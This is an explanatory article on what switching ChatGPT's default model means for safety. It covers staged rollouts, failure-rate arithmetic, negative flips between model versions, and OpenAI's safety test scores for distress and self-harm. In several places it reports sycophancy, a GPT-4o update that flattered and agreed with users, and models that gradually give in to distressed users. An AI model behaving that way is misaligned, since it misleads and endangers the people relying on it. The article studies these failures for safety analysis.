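# Switching the default model of a mass-market AI assistant: what it changes for safety

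## What a default model is, and how one is switched

The most widely used AI assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation, is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) put its audience at one billion people a week, and by October the figure had passed 1.2 billion, according to The Free Press Journal. ChatGPT's answers come from a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce text. OpenAI keeps several such models in service at once. The default model is the one that answers users who have not chosen a model, and a switch replaces it with another for a whole class of users.

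The default model handles much of an assistant's traffic. In June 2026 ChatGPT's default was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described as the product's most-used model. If a new default flatters users more than the old one did, or responds worse to someone in distress, the change affects people who never asked for a new model. Engineers call a behaviour that is worse in the new model a regression.

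### What stands behind an answer

The model is only one of several layers between a question and its answer, and OpenAI can change most of them separately.

A model's name can cover many versions, and a fixed, dated version is called a snapshot. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log, list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, all released under that same name. OpenAI then withdrew the last one because it was too agreeable. One update extended the model's knowledge from November 2023 to June 2024, and others changed its writing, its use of emoji and its handling of files. OpenAI conceded that it could not tell users exactly how the responses differed after the August 2024 update. Someone who used GPT-4o in both summer 2024 and spring 2025 had in effect used two different models.

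The same name can also cover two versions at once. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT's ordinary chat but kept the older version in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming. A test of "GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore weak evidence about the chat default unless the tester states which version was tested.

Before the user's first message, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider writes. The provider can rewrite these instructions without retraining the model. OpenAI did this in May 2025 to make GPT-4o call the image generator more reliably, and in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational".

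Some models reason at length before they answer, and the provider sets how long. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time at the two lower settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened the Extended setting, which people select when they want more care, and did not restore it until 4 February. For those 25 days, users who selected Extended got less reasoning than before, although the model's name had not changed.

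A router is software that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI made one central to ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system" that could pass a hard question to a slower reasoning model. For safety, the router also sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In October 2025 it began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, because OpenAI had updated that model and judged that it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did.

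Some models are also not listed in any menu. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini as a fallback for users who had reached the message limit for the main model. In July OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which had the same role.

An assistant also has system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model. One example is a classifier, a separate program that screens messages or responses and can block them. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes real-time checks and monitoring on top of the protections that GPT-5.6 acquired in training. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT may alert if automated systems and human reviewers see signs of a serious suicide risk. Such safeguards can stay in place after a switch and may catch some of a weaker model's mistakes, so a test of the model alone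 does not measure exactly what users experience.

A switch seldom changes only the model. On the day GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, OpenAI also began letting ChatGPT draw more heavily on some paying users' past chats, files and Gmail accounts. GPT-6 arrived with Intelligent UI, a feature that puts charts, buttons and small tools inside answers, and could start replying before it had finished reasoning. When people complain after a switch, the cause may be one of these other changes rather than the new model.

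### The record for ChatGPT

The table below tracks the default model for ordinary chat. "Go" is OpenAI's low-cost subscription. Plus and Pro are its more expensive plans for individuals, and Business, Enterprise and Edu are for organisations. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own logs, and the rest come from the press. Windows Central's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Go* covers August 2025, and Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) covers December 2025. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*, Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* cover November 2026.

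| Date | New default | Who moved to it | Who could keep the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Free and paid users; free users only up to a usage limit | Paid users had a menu of other models |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | All logged-in users; Enterprise and Edu later | At first nobody; after protests, subscribers on Plus ($20 a month) |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Free and Go users, for every prompt | GPT-5.1 stayed in ChatGPT until 11 March 2026 |
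| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | All users | GPT-5.2 stayed in ChatGPT until 12 June 2026 |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | All users | Paid users, for three months |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Plus, Pro); GPT-5.6 Luna (Free, Go) | Plus and Pro that day; Free and Go within the week | OpenAI's announcement offered no way to keep GPT-5.5 Instant |
| 7–8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol (paid plans); GPT-6 Luna (Free, Go) | Paid plans from 7 October; Free and Go from 8 October | Paid users who selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name |
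| 23 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (paid plans only) | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, gradually | Paid users could select GPT-6, and GPT-5.6 Sol until 23 December |

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations with it continued on GPT-5.3 Instant or one of two GPT-5.4 models.

Default models are being replaced more often. GPT-4o was the default for about fifteen months, but in 2026 the intervals between switches were 63 days, 93 days, 62 days and, for paying users, 47 days. A harm that builds up slowly, such as growing dependence on the assistant, may not become visible until after the next switch, when it is hard to tell which model caused it. The table understates the amount of change because it omits updates made under an unchanged name. GPT-5.5 Instant had two such updates during its three months as the default. The second, on 24 June, changed how the model behaved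 when people asked for advice or were making a decision, which matters for safety.

### How fast a switch reaches people

For ChatGPT as a whole, these changes mostly happen in stages, though people often describe them as happening overnight. OpenAI's note on GPT-5 described it as "slowly rolling out", with Enterprise and Edu customers to follow. In August 2026, Plus and Pro users got GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of the announcement. Free and Go users got Luna during that week and unlimited text chats the week after. *Бесплатный ChatGPT прокачали* (2026) reported that the switch to GPT-6 started with the paid plans and began reaching free accounts gradually the next day. GPT-6.2 also spread gradually, and in companies it also depended on what the administrator decided.

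During a gradual switch, two people with the same plan can get answers from different models for some days. A complaint or test from that period is difficult to interpret unless someone has recorded which model answered. A gradual switch also gives a provider who watches closely a chance to stop before everyone has moved.

"Overnight" is a fair description of the switch for an individual user, because her account has one model in the evening and another in the morning, with no mixture in between. Retirements are even more abrupt, because OpenAI sets a date for them. On 12 June 2026, OpenAI removed all three GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to the corresponding GPT-5.5 model. A user could return to a long conversation and find a different model continuing it.

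### Free and paid users no longer share a default

Until the summer of 2026, ChatGPT had, roughly speaking, one default model. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, went to everyone in May, and a subscription mainly bought the right to keep its predecessor for a while, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* noted. Since August, the default has depended on the subscription plan. Plus and Pro subscribers start with the larger model, Sol, while Free and Go users get Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 family, and cannot select Sol. The Think button, which gives free users longer reasoning, also runs on Luna.

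Earlier splits were smaller. In November 2024, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o only to the paid tiers. In December 2025, it switched off automatic routing for Free and Go users, so GPT-5.2 Instant answered every prompt unless the user chose the Thinking model. Storyboard18 reported that this removed a safeguard, because the router used to send emotionally difficult conversations to a reasoning model. The criticism has some force, but OpenAI's log shows that those conversations had been going to the fast model since October, so users lost less in December than the report implies. The more important question is whether OpenAI was right to send those conversations to the fast model in the first place. Plus and Pro users kept some automatic routing until OpenAI ended it in September 2026, except that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

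Whether the August split harmed free users was disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* carried a headline saying that OpenAI "restricts free users to its weakest model". OpenAI objected that Luna was still an improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users had before. The Decoder accepted this but replied that free users had lost all access to the company's frontier reasoning models. Both are right, because OpenAI compares free users with themselves a month earlier, while The Decoder compares them with paying users. OpenAI's comparison is the one needed to judge whether a switch made something worse, and The Decoder's is needed to judge who has the better protection. OpenAI's evidence for the improvement, however, was an internal evaluation.

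That second comparison became more pressing in November, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 kept to its safety policy in 91 to 94 per cent of difficult test conversations with teenagers, against 77 to 80 per cent for GPT-6. The new model went to paying customers, while Free and Go users stayed on GPT-6 Luna. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that OpenAI had given no date for moving them. The percentages do not cover Luna, but they show that a safety improvement in "ChatGPT" may, for a time, not reach teenagers without a subscription.

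OpenAI's models also reach people through assistants that other companies run. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were available in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, according to GeekWeek. Which model is the default in such a product is a separate choice, and its users are one more company removed from that decision.

### How a switch differs from an optional release

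Providers also release models that people must seek out. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, it put the model in a submenu for paying users, and anyone who opened that menu knew they were trying something new. Switching the default differs from this in three ways.

First, users do not choose a default model. For example, OpenAI moved everyone on the "Latest" entry in ChatGPT's menu to GPT-6, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. The people who are moved this way include children, people in a crisis, and people who do not know that an assistant can run on different models.

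Users may also not know that their default model has changed. OpenAI publishes release notes, and it has said that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask. But users have to think of asking, and the labels don't always help. Paying users, for example, see "GPT-6" in the menu without the word "Sol". OpenAI's own pages have also been inconsistent. According to its release note of 7 October, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, but in the second half of November its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as their default, so a free user who tried to find out which model was answering could have got the wrong answer.

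Finally, free users usually cannot decline a switch. After the protests over GPT-5, users needed a subscription to get GPT-4o back, and in May 2026 only paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant. A free user who dislikes the new default can put up with it, pay, or leave. Paying only delays the change, since OpenAI eventually withdraws the old model from subscribers too. If people avoid an optional model, its maker can see the low usage and ask why, but a default keeps much of its traffic even if it is worse, so usage is a weaker signal and the provider has to look for regressions deliberately.

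## Why the number of users changes the risk

A provider can test a new model on thousands of conversations, but after the switch the model answers hundreds of millions of people. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can then happen many times a day. Simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate of how often, though the estimate depends on its assumptions.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose OpenAI runs 10,000 test conversations with a new model and finds no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, or just low enough for the tests to miss it by chance. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 10,000 tests, that is a failure rate of about 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a run of 10,000 tests would include at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

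ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.03 per cent would mean 360,000 failed conversations a week. That is an upper limit, and the real number could be far lower. To bring the limit down to 1,000 a week, OpenAI would have to run 3.6 million tests without a failure.

Some of these assumptions make the number too low and others make it too high. Many people have more than one conversation a week, but free and paid users have had different defaults since August 2026, so a fault in one model reaches only some of the 1.2 billion. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations and that graders notice every failure. Providers often pick hard cases, and 10,000 passes on hard cases are better evidence than 10,000 passes on ordinary ones. But if a model fails only after hundreds of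 messages and every test is ten messages long, the tests will miss that failure even if there are a million of them.

### One percentage point, up or down

Most conversations with ChatGPT carry little risk, so the number of users in a vulnerable state matters more than the total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show signs of such a state in a given week, for three groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied those shares to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, which gave about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The table applies the same shares to 1.2 billion users. The last column shows how many more people would get a bad response each week if the new model failed one more in every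 hundred of these vulnerable users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 1.2 billion users | One percentage point of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 8,400 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 18,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 18,000 |

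These figures assume that the shares stayed the same while the number of users grew by half, and that each person has one relevant exchange a week. One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows could count some people more than once.

The shares are uncertain. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and that its detection system produces false alarms. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber true cases even if the detector is good. For example, if 1,500 of a million users showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,485 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

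Also, not every bad response harms someone. One may omit a helpline number that the person already knows, while another may encourage someone who is about to act. To estimate from the 18,000 how many people are harmed, we would need to know how often each kind of response changes what a person does.

The same arithmetic applies when the new model is better. If it handles one more in every hundred of these conversations well, 18,000 people a week with signs of suicidal planning get a better response without having to find a setting or pay for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports such a change on 3 October 2025, when the company updated the default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards became 65 per cent less common in difficult live conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

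The number of people the update helped depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI's announcement did not give. If 10 per cent of responses fell short before the update, 3.5 per cent did afterwards, and about 36,000 of the 560,000 people benefited each week. If the starting rate was 1 per cent, about 3,600 did. OpenAI's test scores cannot supply the starting rate, because the company chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and said that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

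Improvements reach as many users as faults do, so delaying a release can also do harm. Suppose a new model is either one point better or one point worse for users with signs of suicidal planning, and the provider does not know which. If the model is better, a week of extra testing means that users miss 18,000 good responses. If it is worse and stays in service for 13 weeks, roughly the time that GPT-5.5 Instant was the default, users receive 234,000 more bad responses. If the extra week is certain to expose the fault, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the model is worse exceeds 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent. The case for waiting is weaker if the test is less likely to find the fault, or if the provider would notice it sooner after release.

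### How many users it takes to see a change

Noticing a small rise in a rare failure requires large groups. Suppose 0.10 per cent of users get a seriously bad response in a given week under the old model and 0.11 per cent do under the new one. Across 1.2 billion users, that difference is 120,000 people a week. To detect it, a provider could compare two randomly chosen groups, one on each model. The usual formula for the size of each group is

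n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The value 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 1.6 million users in each group. Because the difference is squared, a rise half as large, to 0.105 per cent, takes about four times as many.

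1.6 million users are little more than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's audience, so the size of that audience helps the company find small faults as well as spreading them. An outside researcher who sends 10,000 test messages to each model is much less able to find such faults. If the failure rate started at 0.10 per cent, it would have to rise to about 0.27 per cent for the researcher to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

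Even OpenAI can have too few users to measure a change in a small enough group. Users with signs of suicidal planning make up 0.15 per cent of its audience. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent in the share of them who get a bad response takes about 8,200 such users in each comparison group. Each comparison group therefore has to contain some 5.4 million users of all kinds, which is feasible for OpenAI.

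If teenagers are 5 per cent of users and show signs of crisis as often as adults do (both are assumptions), each group would need about 109 million users to include 8,200 teenagers showing those signs. One of the two groups would be on the new model, so the provider would have given it to about a tenth of its audience before it had a reliable answer about teenagers in crisis. With 1.6 million users in each group, there would be only 120 such teenagers per group, and the test would reliably detect an increase in bad responses only if their share rose from 5 to about 16 per cent.

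Running the comparison for longer helps only to a limited extent, because many of the same people come back each week and the next switch may be only two months away. Detection errors also make the models harder to compare. Providers do not always know a user's age. If half of the conversations flagged as crises are false alarms on which the two models do equally well, the measured difference halves, and the provider needs roughly four times as many flagged conversations to detect it. For groups this small, a provider has to rely mainly on simulated conversations and on reports from users, families and doctors.

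### When the average improves and some cases get worse

An average can also rise while the new model does worse on many individual cases. Suppose the old model handles 90 cases out of 100 well and the new one handles 92. The following breakdown fits those totals:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 85 | 5 |
| **Old model wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The five cases in the top right corner are negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Accuracy rose by two points, but that figure doesn't show that 12 cases changed or that five of the new model's eight errors were new.

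Seven improvements don't necessarily outweigh five flips, because some cases matter more than others. The seven might be questions about grammar, while the five might be people asking how much paracetamol is dangerous. People also learn from experience what an assistant is good at, so after a flip they may trust it on a question it used to get right and now gets wrong.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used an online game to study this problem of misplaced experience. Paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so always accepting it would on average earn nothing. Workers could also reject the advice and have the right answer computed, for no gain or loss. To make money, they had to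 learn where the program failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the program's accuracy to 85 per cent. When the update introduced errors on new kinds of objects, workers did worse than they would have done with the old program. When it only removed errors, they did better. Workers found out after every round whether they had been right. ChatGPT's users often never find out, so they may take much longer to notice that a new model makes different errors.

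Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example above it is 85 out of 90, or 94 per cent. They then trained programs to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. With one standard method, the program trained on 5,000 examples was better overall, yet its compatibility score was only 40 per cent. Penalising new errors during training raised such scores with little loss of accuracy at first, but raising them further made the predictions less accurate.

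Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted flips as a share of all cases, which gives 5 per cent in the example. In image recognition, they found that flips occur even when the new model is no more accurate. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting points, were both 78.3 per cent accurate but disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the images. Moving to a larger network cut the error rate from 30.24 to 25.85 per cent, but 4.89 per cent of cases were negative flips. Training the larger network to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one had got right, reduced negative flips to 2.92 per cent but raised the error rate slightly, to 26.53 per cent.

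Other researchers divide flips by different totals, so their flip rates are not directly comparable. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides them by the new model's errors. By that measure, the 5 per cent flip rate in the example becomes 62.5 per cent.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to language models. The researchers adapted two generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, to a test in which the model picks the sensible ending for a short text. Accuracy hardly changed, from 72.74 to 72.91 per cent, but 10.27 per cent of the answers flipped from right to wrong. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to follow the old model wherever its own prediction was wrong and the new model everywhere else. This removed about 40 per cent of the flips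 and raised accuracy to 79.53 per cent. For another pair of models on the same test, flips increased slightly. They also warned that the adapter might pass on the old model's biases, but did not test this. That risk is a serious drawback for a safety team, because a switch may be meant to end one of the old model's habits, such as flattering users.

Researchers are still working on prevention. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a way to protect an image classifier's old abilities when it learns new categories, though it may learn the new ones less well. Much of the 2026 research, however, deals with measurement, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single wrong answer after a switch may be due to chance.

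Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 questions to small open models ten times each and used a method from clinical psychology that separates real changes in a patient from measurement error. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but the model got reliably better at 11.0 per cent of the questions and reliably worse at 10.3 per cent. Asking each question only once would have missed 42 per cent of the real changes. For a second pair of models, the number of questions that got worse was no larger than chance could produce, so some of the apparent changes in this research may be due to chance.

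The closest real match to the 90-to-92 example is in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models. Xu and Wu asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on graduate-level knowledge questions rose by 2.3 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0 per cent of the questions. When Xu and Wu shuffled the models' answers at random 1,000 times, the same procedure found almost no changes, so noise is unlikely to explain the result.

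Whether a model looks worse also depends on how strictly the answers are graded. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but the two scored almost the same when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting errors. They also chose tests on which the models still made many mistakes, which leaves more room for change than everyday questions would.

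These experiments all measured correct answers rather than how a model responds to a person in danger. Their results make it likely that a switch also produces negative flips in safety behaviour, but they don't show how often. Without that rate, a better average safety score is weak evidence that no group of users is worse off.

It is hard to keep the old model just for the cases it handles better, because it is hard to know in advance which cases those are. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict flips in small open models using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old one's. No signal worked best across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. This brought a clear gain in only one of the three cases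 they discuss, of 1.8 points on a small set of programming problems. In the other two, using the old model lost about as many correct answers as it gained, or more.

A full rollback has the same problem. In the 90-to-92 example, going back to the old model repairs five cases and breaks seven. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that, for models that judge whether a document answers a search query, returning to the older version after a successful upgrade could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had. A rollback can still be right if the five cases it repairs are dangerous and the seven it breaks are trivial, but people who have begun to rely on the new model will experience it as another switch.

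### When everyone switches at once

A human adviser's mistakes affect only his own clients, but a fault in a default model can affect all its users at once. Suppose each new model has a 1 in 20 chance of a fault that raises the rate of bad responses to users who show signs of suicidal planning by one percentage point. With a single default for everyone, 19 switches out of 20 would add no bad responses of this kind, and the other would add 18,000 a week, for a long-run average of 900. If ten independently built models each served a tenth of the users, the average would be the same, but a fault in any one model would add only 1,800 a week, and the chance of all ten being faulty together would be negligible.

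Using several models also has drawbacks. With ten models, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one has the fault, and somebody has to test and repair all of them. A single default is easier to fix because one rollback reaches every user. In practice, ten models would also share some faults, because companies train on similar text with similar methods. Still, rare large failures are harder to cope with than frequent small ones when help depends on something that cannot expand quickly, such as the staff of a crisis line.

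A shared default also weakens some ordinary protections against error. Someone who doubts an answer may ask a friend, but if the friend asks the same model, the second answer is likely to repeat any mistake in the first. And a prompt that gets past the new model's refusals will tend to work in millions of accounts on the same day.

Once everyone has switched, no users remain on the old model, so the provider can only compare the weeks before the switch with the weeks after, and other things change between them. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by a fifth between August and October 2026, so the number of complaints would have risen by as much even if the old and new models had been equally safe. Complaint rates account for this growth, but they still vary with school holidays, news of a celebrity's suicide, or the kind of people who have recently joined.

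In October 2025, OpenAI reported 65 per cent fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm as it introduced an improved model and additional safeguards. Around that time, it had also widened access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. These changes may well have protected users better, but readers cannot tell from the 65 per cent figure how much of the improvement came from the new model.

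A gradual switch preserves a comparison group for a while, but the comparison is fair only if the provider chooses at random who moves first. When paying users get a model a day before free users, as happened with GPT-6, any difference between the groups may reflect differences between people who pay and people who don't. A provider could instead leave a randomly chosen set of users on the old model for a few weeks. Detecting the rise from 5 to 6 per cent among users with signs of suicidal planning would require about 5.4 million people in that set, less than 0.5 per cent of ChatGPT's users.

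## Safety tests before a switch

Before releasing a new default model, OpenAI tests it on fixed or simulated conversations, a method called offline evaluation. The company publishes the results in a system card. It published the card on the day the switch began for the August and October 2026 switches, and 24 days after the October 2025 update.

Offline tests can expose faults before they harm anyone, but only the kinds of fault that someone has thought to look for. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth, when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

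### How the tests work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 switch, describes the company's main test set, the Production Benchmarks, which consists of difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic. The new model writes a reply, and a language model used as a grader checks whether the reply contains anything that OpenAI's policy forbids. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies that pass, so a score of 0.93 means that 7 per cent of replies broke the policy.

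OpenAI chose hard cases because its models had come to pass nearly all of the older, easier ones, and a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them. Because the cases are deliberately hard, the scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use.

OpenAI built the test set around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose the old and new models each fail on 5 prompts in 100, but on different ones. A test made of the old model's five failures would give the old model 0 and the new one a perfect score, although neither is safer overall. The test would leave out the new model's own failures, the negative flips. A rise in these scores may therefore come partly from how OpenAI picked the cases. Because that choice favours the new model, it is less likely to explain a fall.

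The not_unsafe score also measures only whether a reply contains something it shouldn't, so a reply to a suicidal teenager can pass without giving a crisis line's number. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses media for families, tested ChatGPT for such omissions before and after August 2026, when OpenAI introduced both the GPT-5.6 defaults and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for younger users. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, three child psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. Raj reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that the share of responses to those prompts naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. OpenAI's own self-harm score for under-18s did not fall over the same switch.

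The study cannot separate the effect of the new models from that of the new teen settings. *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the study, saying that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. That objection applies more to alerts to parents than to whether a reply names a hotline.

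Some failures appear only late in a conversation. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also has a simulated user talk to the model at length and try to draw a bad response from it. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so each run differs, and the grader checks every reply rather than only the last. This method can catch a model that starts well but gradually gives in to the user. But it depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real person in distress, who may be confused or withdrawn rather than pushy. It also cannot show a dependence that grows over weeks, because it simulates only a single conversation.

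OpenAI runs all these tests without system-level safeguards. If it left the filters on, good ones could hide a deteriorating model until they failed. But the August card has no not_unsafe scores for the model and filters together, so when OpenAI responds to a poor score by adding a filter, readers have to trust that the filter works.

OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting available in ChatGPT, which handles most of the traffic, and capability at the highest. If longer reasoning makes a model both more careful and more capable, both tests cover the riskier case. That assumption is reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't test it in the card. Someone who selects longer reasoning for a personal problem is using a setting for which OpenAI has published no safety scores.

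Small mistakes in a test's settings can change its results. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised the health scores in its card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of the GPT-6 family, because it had misconfigured the original test.

### October 2025: a new default as the safety fix

On 3 October 2025 the switch was itself the safety measure. OpenAI replaced the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant with one that it had trained to recognise distress and to guide people towards help from others, working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI tested both versions on the same cases:

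| not_unsafe score (higher is better) | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, user states an intention | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user seeks instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The first two gains look large partly because of how OpenAI built the tests. On the mental health cases, the failure rate fell from 72.7 to 7.4 per cent, a reduction of 90 per cent. OpenAI created both tests for this update, around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them on the August version only afterwards. The August version was therefore tested largely on its own kind of mistakes. OpenAI's estimate of the overall reduction in responses that fell short of its standards was lower, at 65 to 80 per cent.

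The self-harm tests are a fairer comparison because they already existed when the August version came out. On these tests, the update cut failures by a little under half, from 12.6 to 6.7 per cent for stated intentions and from 19.5 to 11.0 per cent for instructions. That is still a large improvement to deliver to every user of the default model at once.

Some scores got slightly worse after the update. The extremism score worsened by less than a point, which may be chance. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent. With that many questions, a three-point rise is probably real. Most people would accept these losses for the safety gains, but they show that a safety update can make a model worse at something else.

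Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reported that OpenAI also began to treat emotional reliance as a safety problem and said that this would be a standard expectation of future models. Emotional reliance was later the category in which GPT-6 Luna did worst with teenagers.

### What became of safety routing

Until that update, OpenAI's router sent conversations with signs of acute distress from the fast default model to a slower reasoning model. The August scores may explain this, since the fast model failed almost three times in four on the hard mental health cases.

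A router protects users only in the conversations it detects. Suppose it had detected 90 per cent of such conversations and the reasoning model had failed on 5 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent would have stayed with the fast model, which failed 72.7 per cent of the time, so about 12 per cent of all these conversations would have gone wrong. The October version of the fast model failed on 7.4 per cent without a router. On these hypothetical figures for the router, improving the default model protects more people than routing does.

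Combining the same router with the improved default would have cut failures further, to about 5 per cent. OpenAI instead relied on the updated Instant model, which it judged to be as good as the reasoning model in these conversations. Outsiders could not check that judgement because the published table compares two versions of Instant and has no scores for the reasoning model.

Routing then gradually became less important. In August 2026, a single model took over both quick replies and longer reasoning for Plus and Pro users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users, adds new safeguards* (2026). By late September, only switches for safety remained. The default's score at low reasoning is therefore a better guide to the response a person in crisis will get than it was in 2025, when a different model might have answered.

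### August 2026: mixed results for GPT-5.6

When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026, the new models were not safer on every test. The table shows selected scores. It lists GPT-5.5 Instant twice, once as launched in May and once as it stood just before the switch, after the June update.

| not_unsafe score | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
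|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Self-harm, single reply | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversation | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversation | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |

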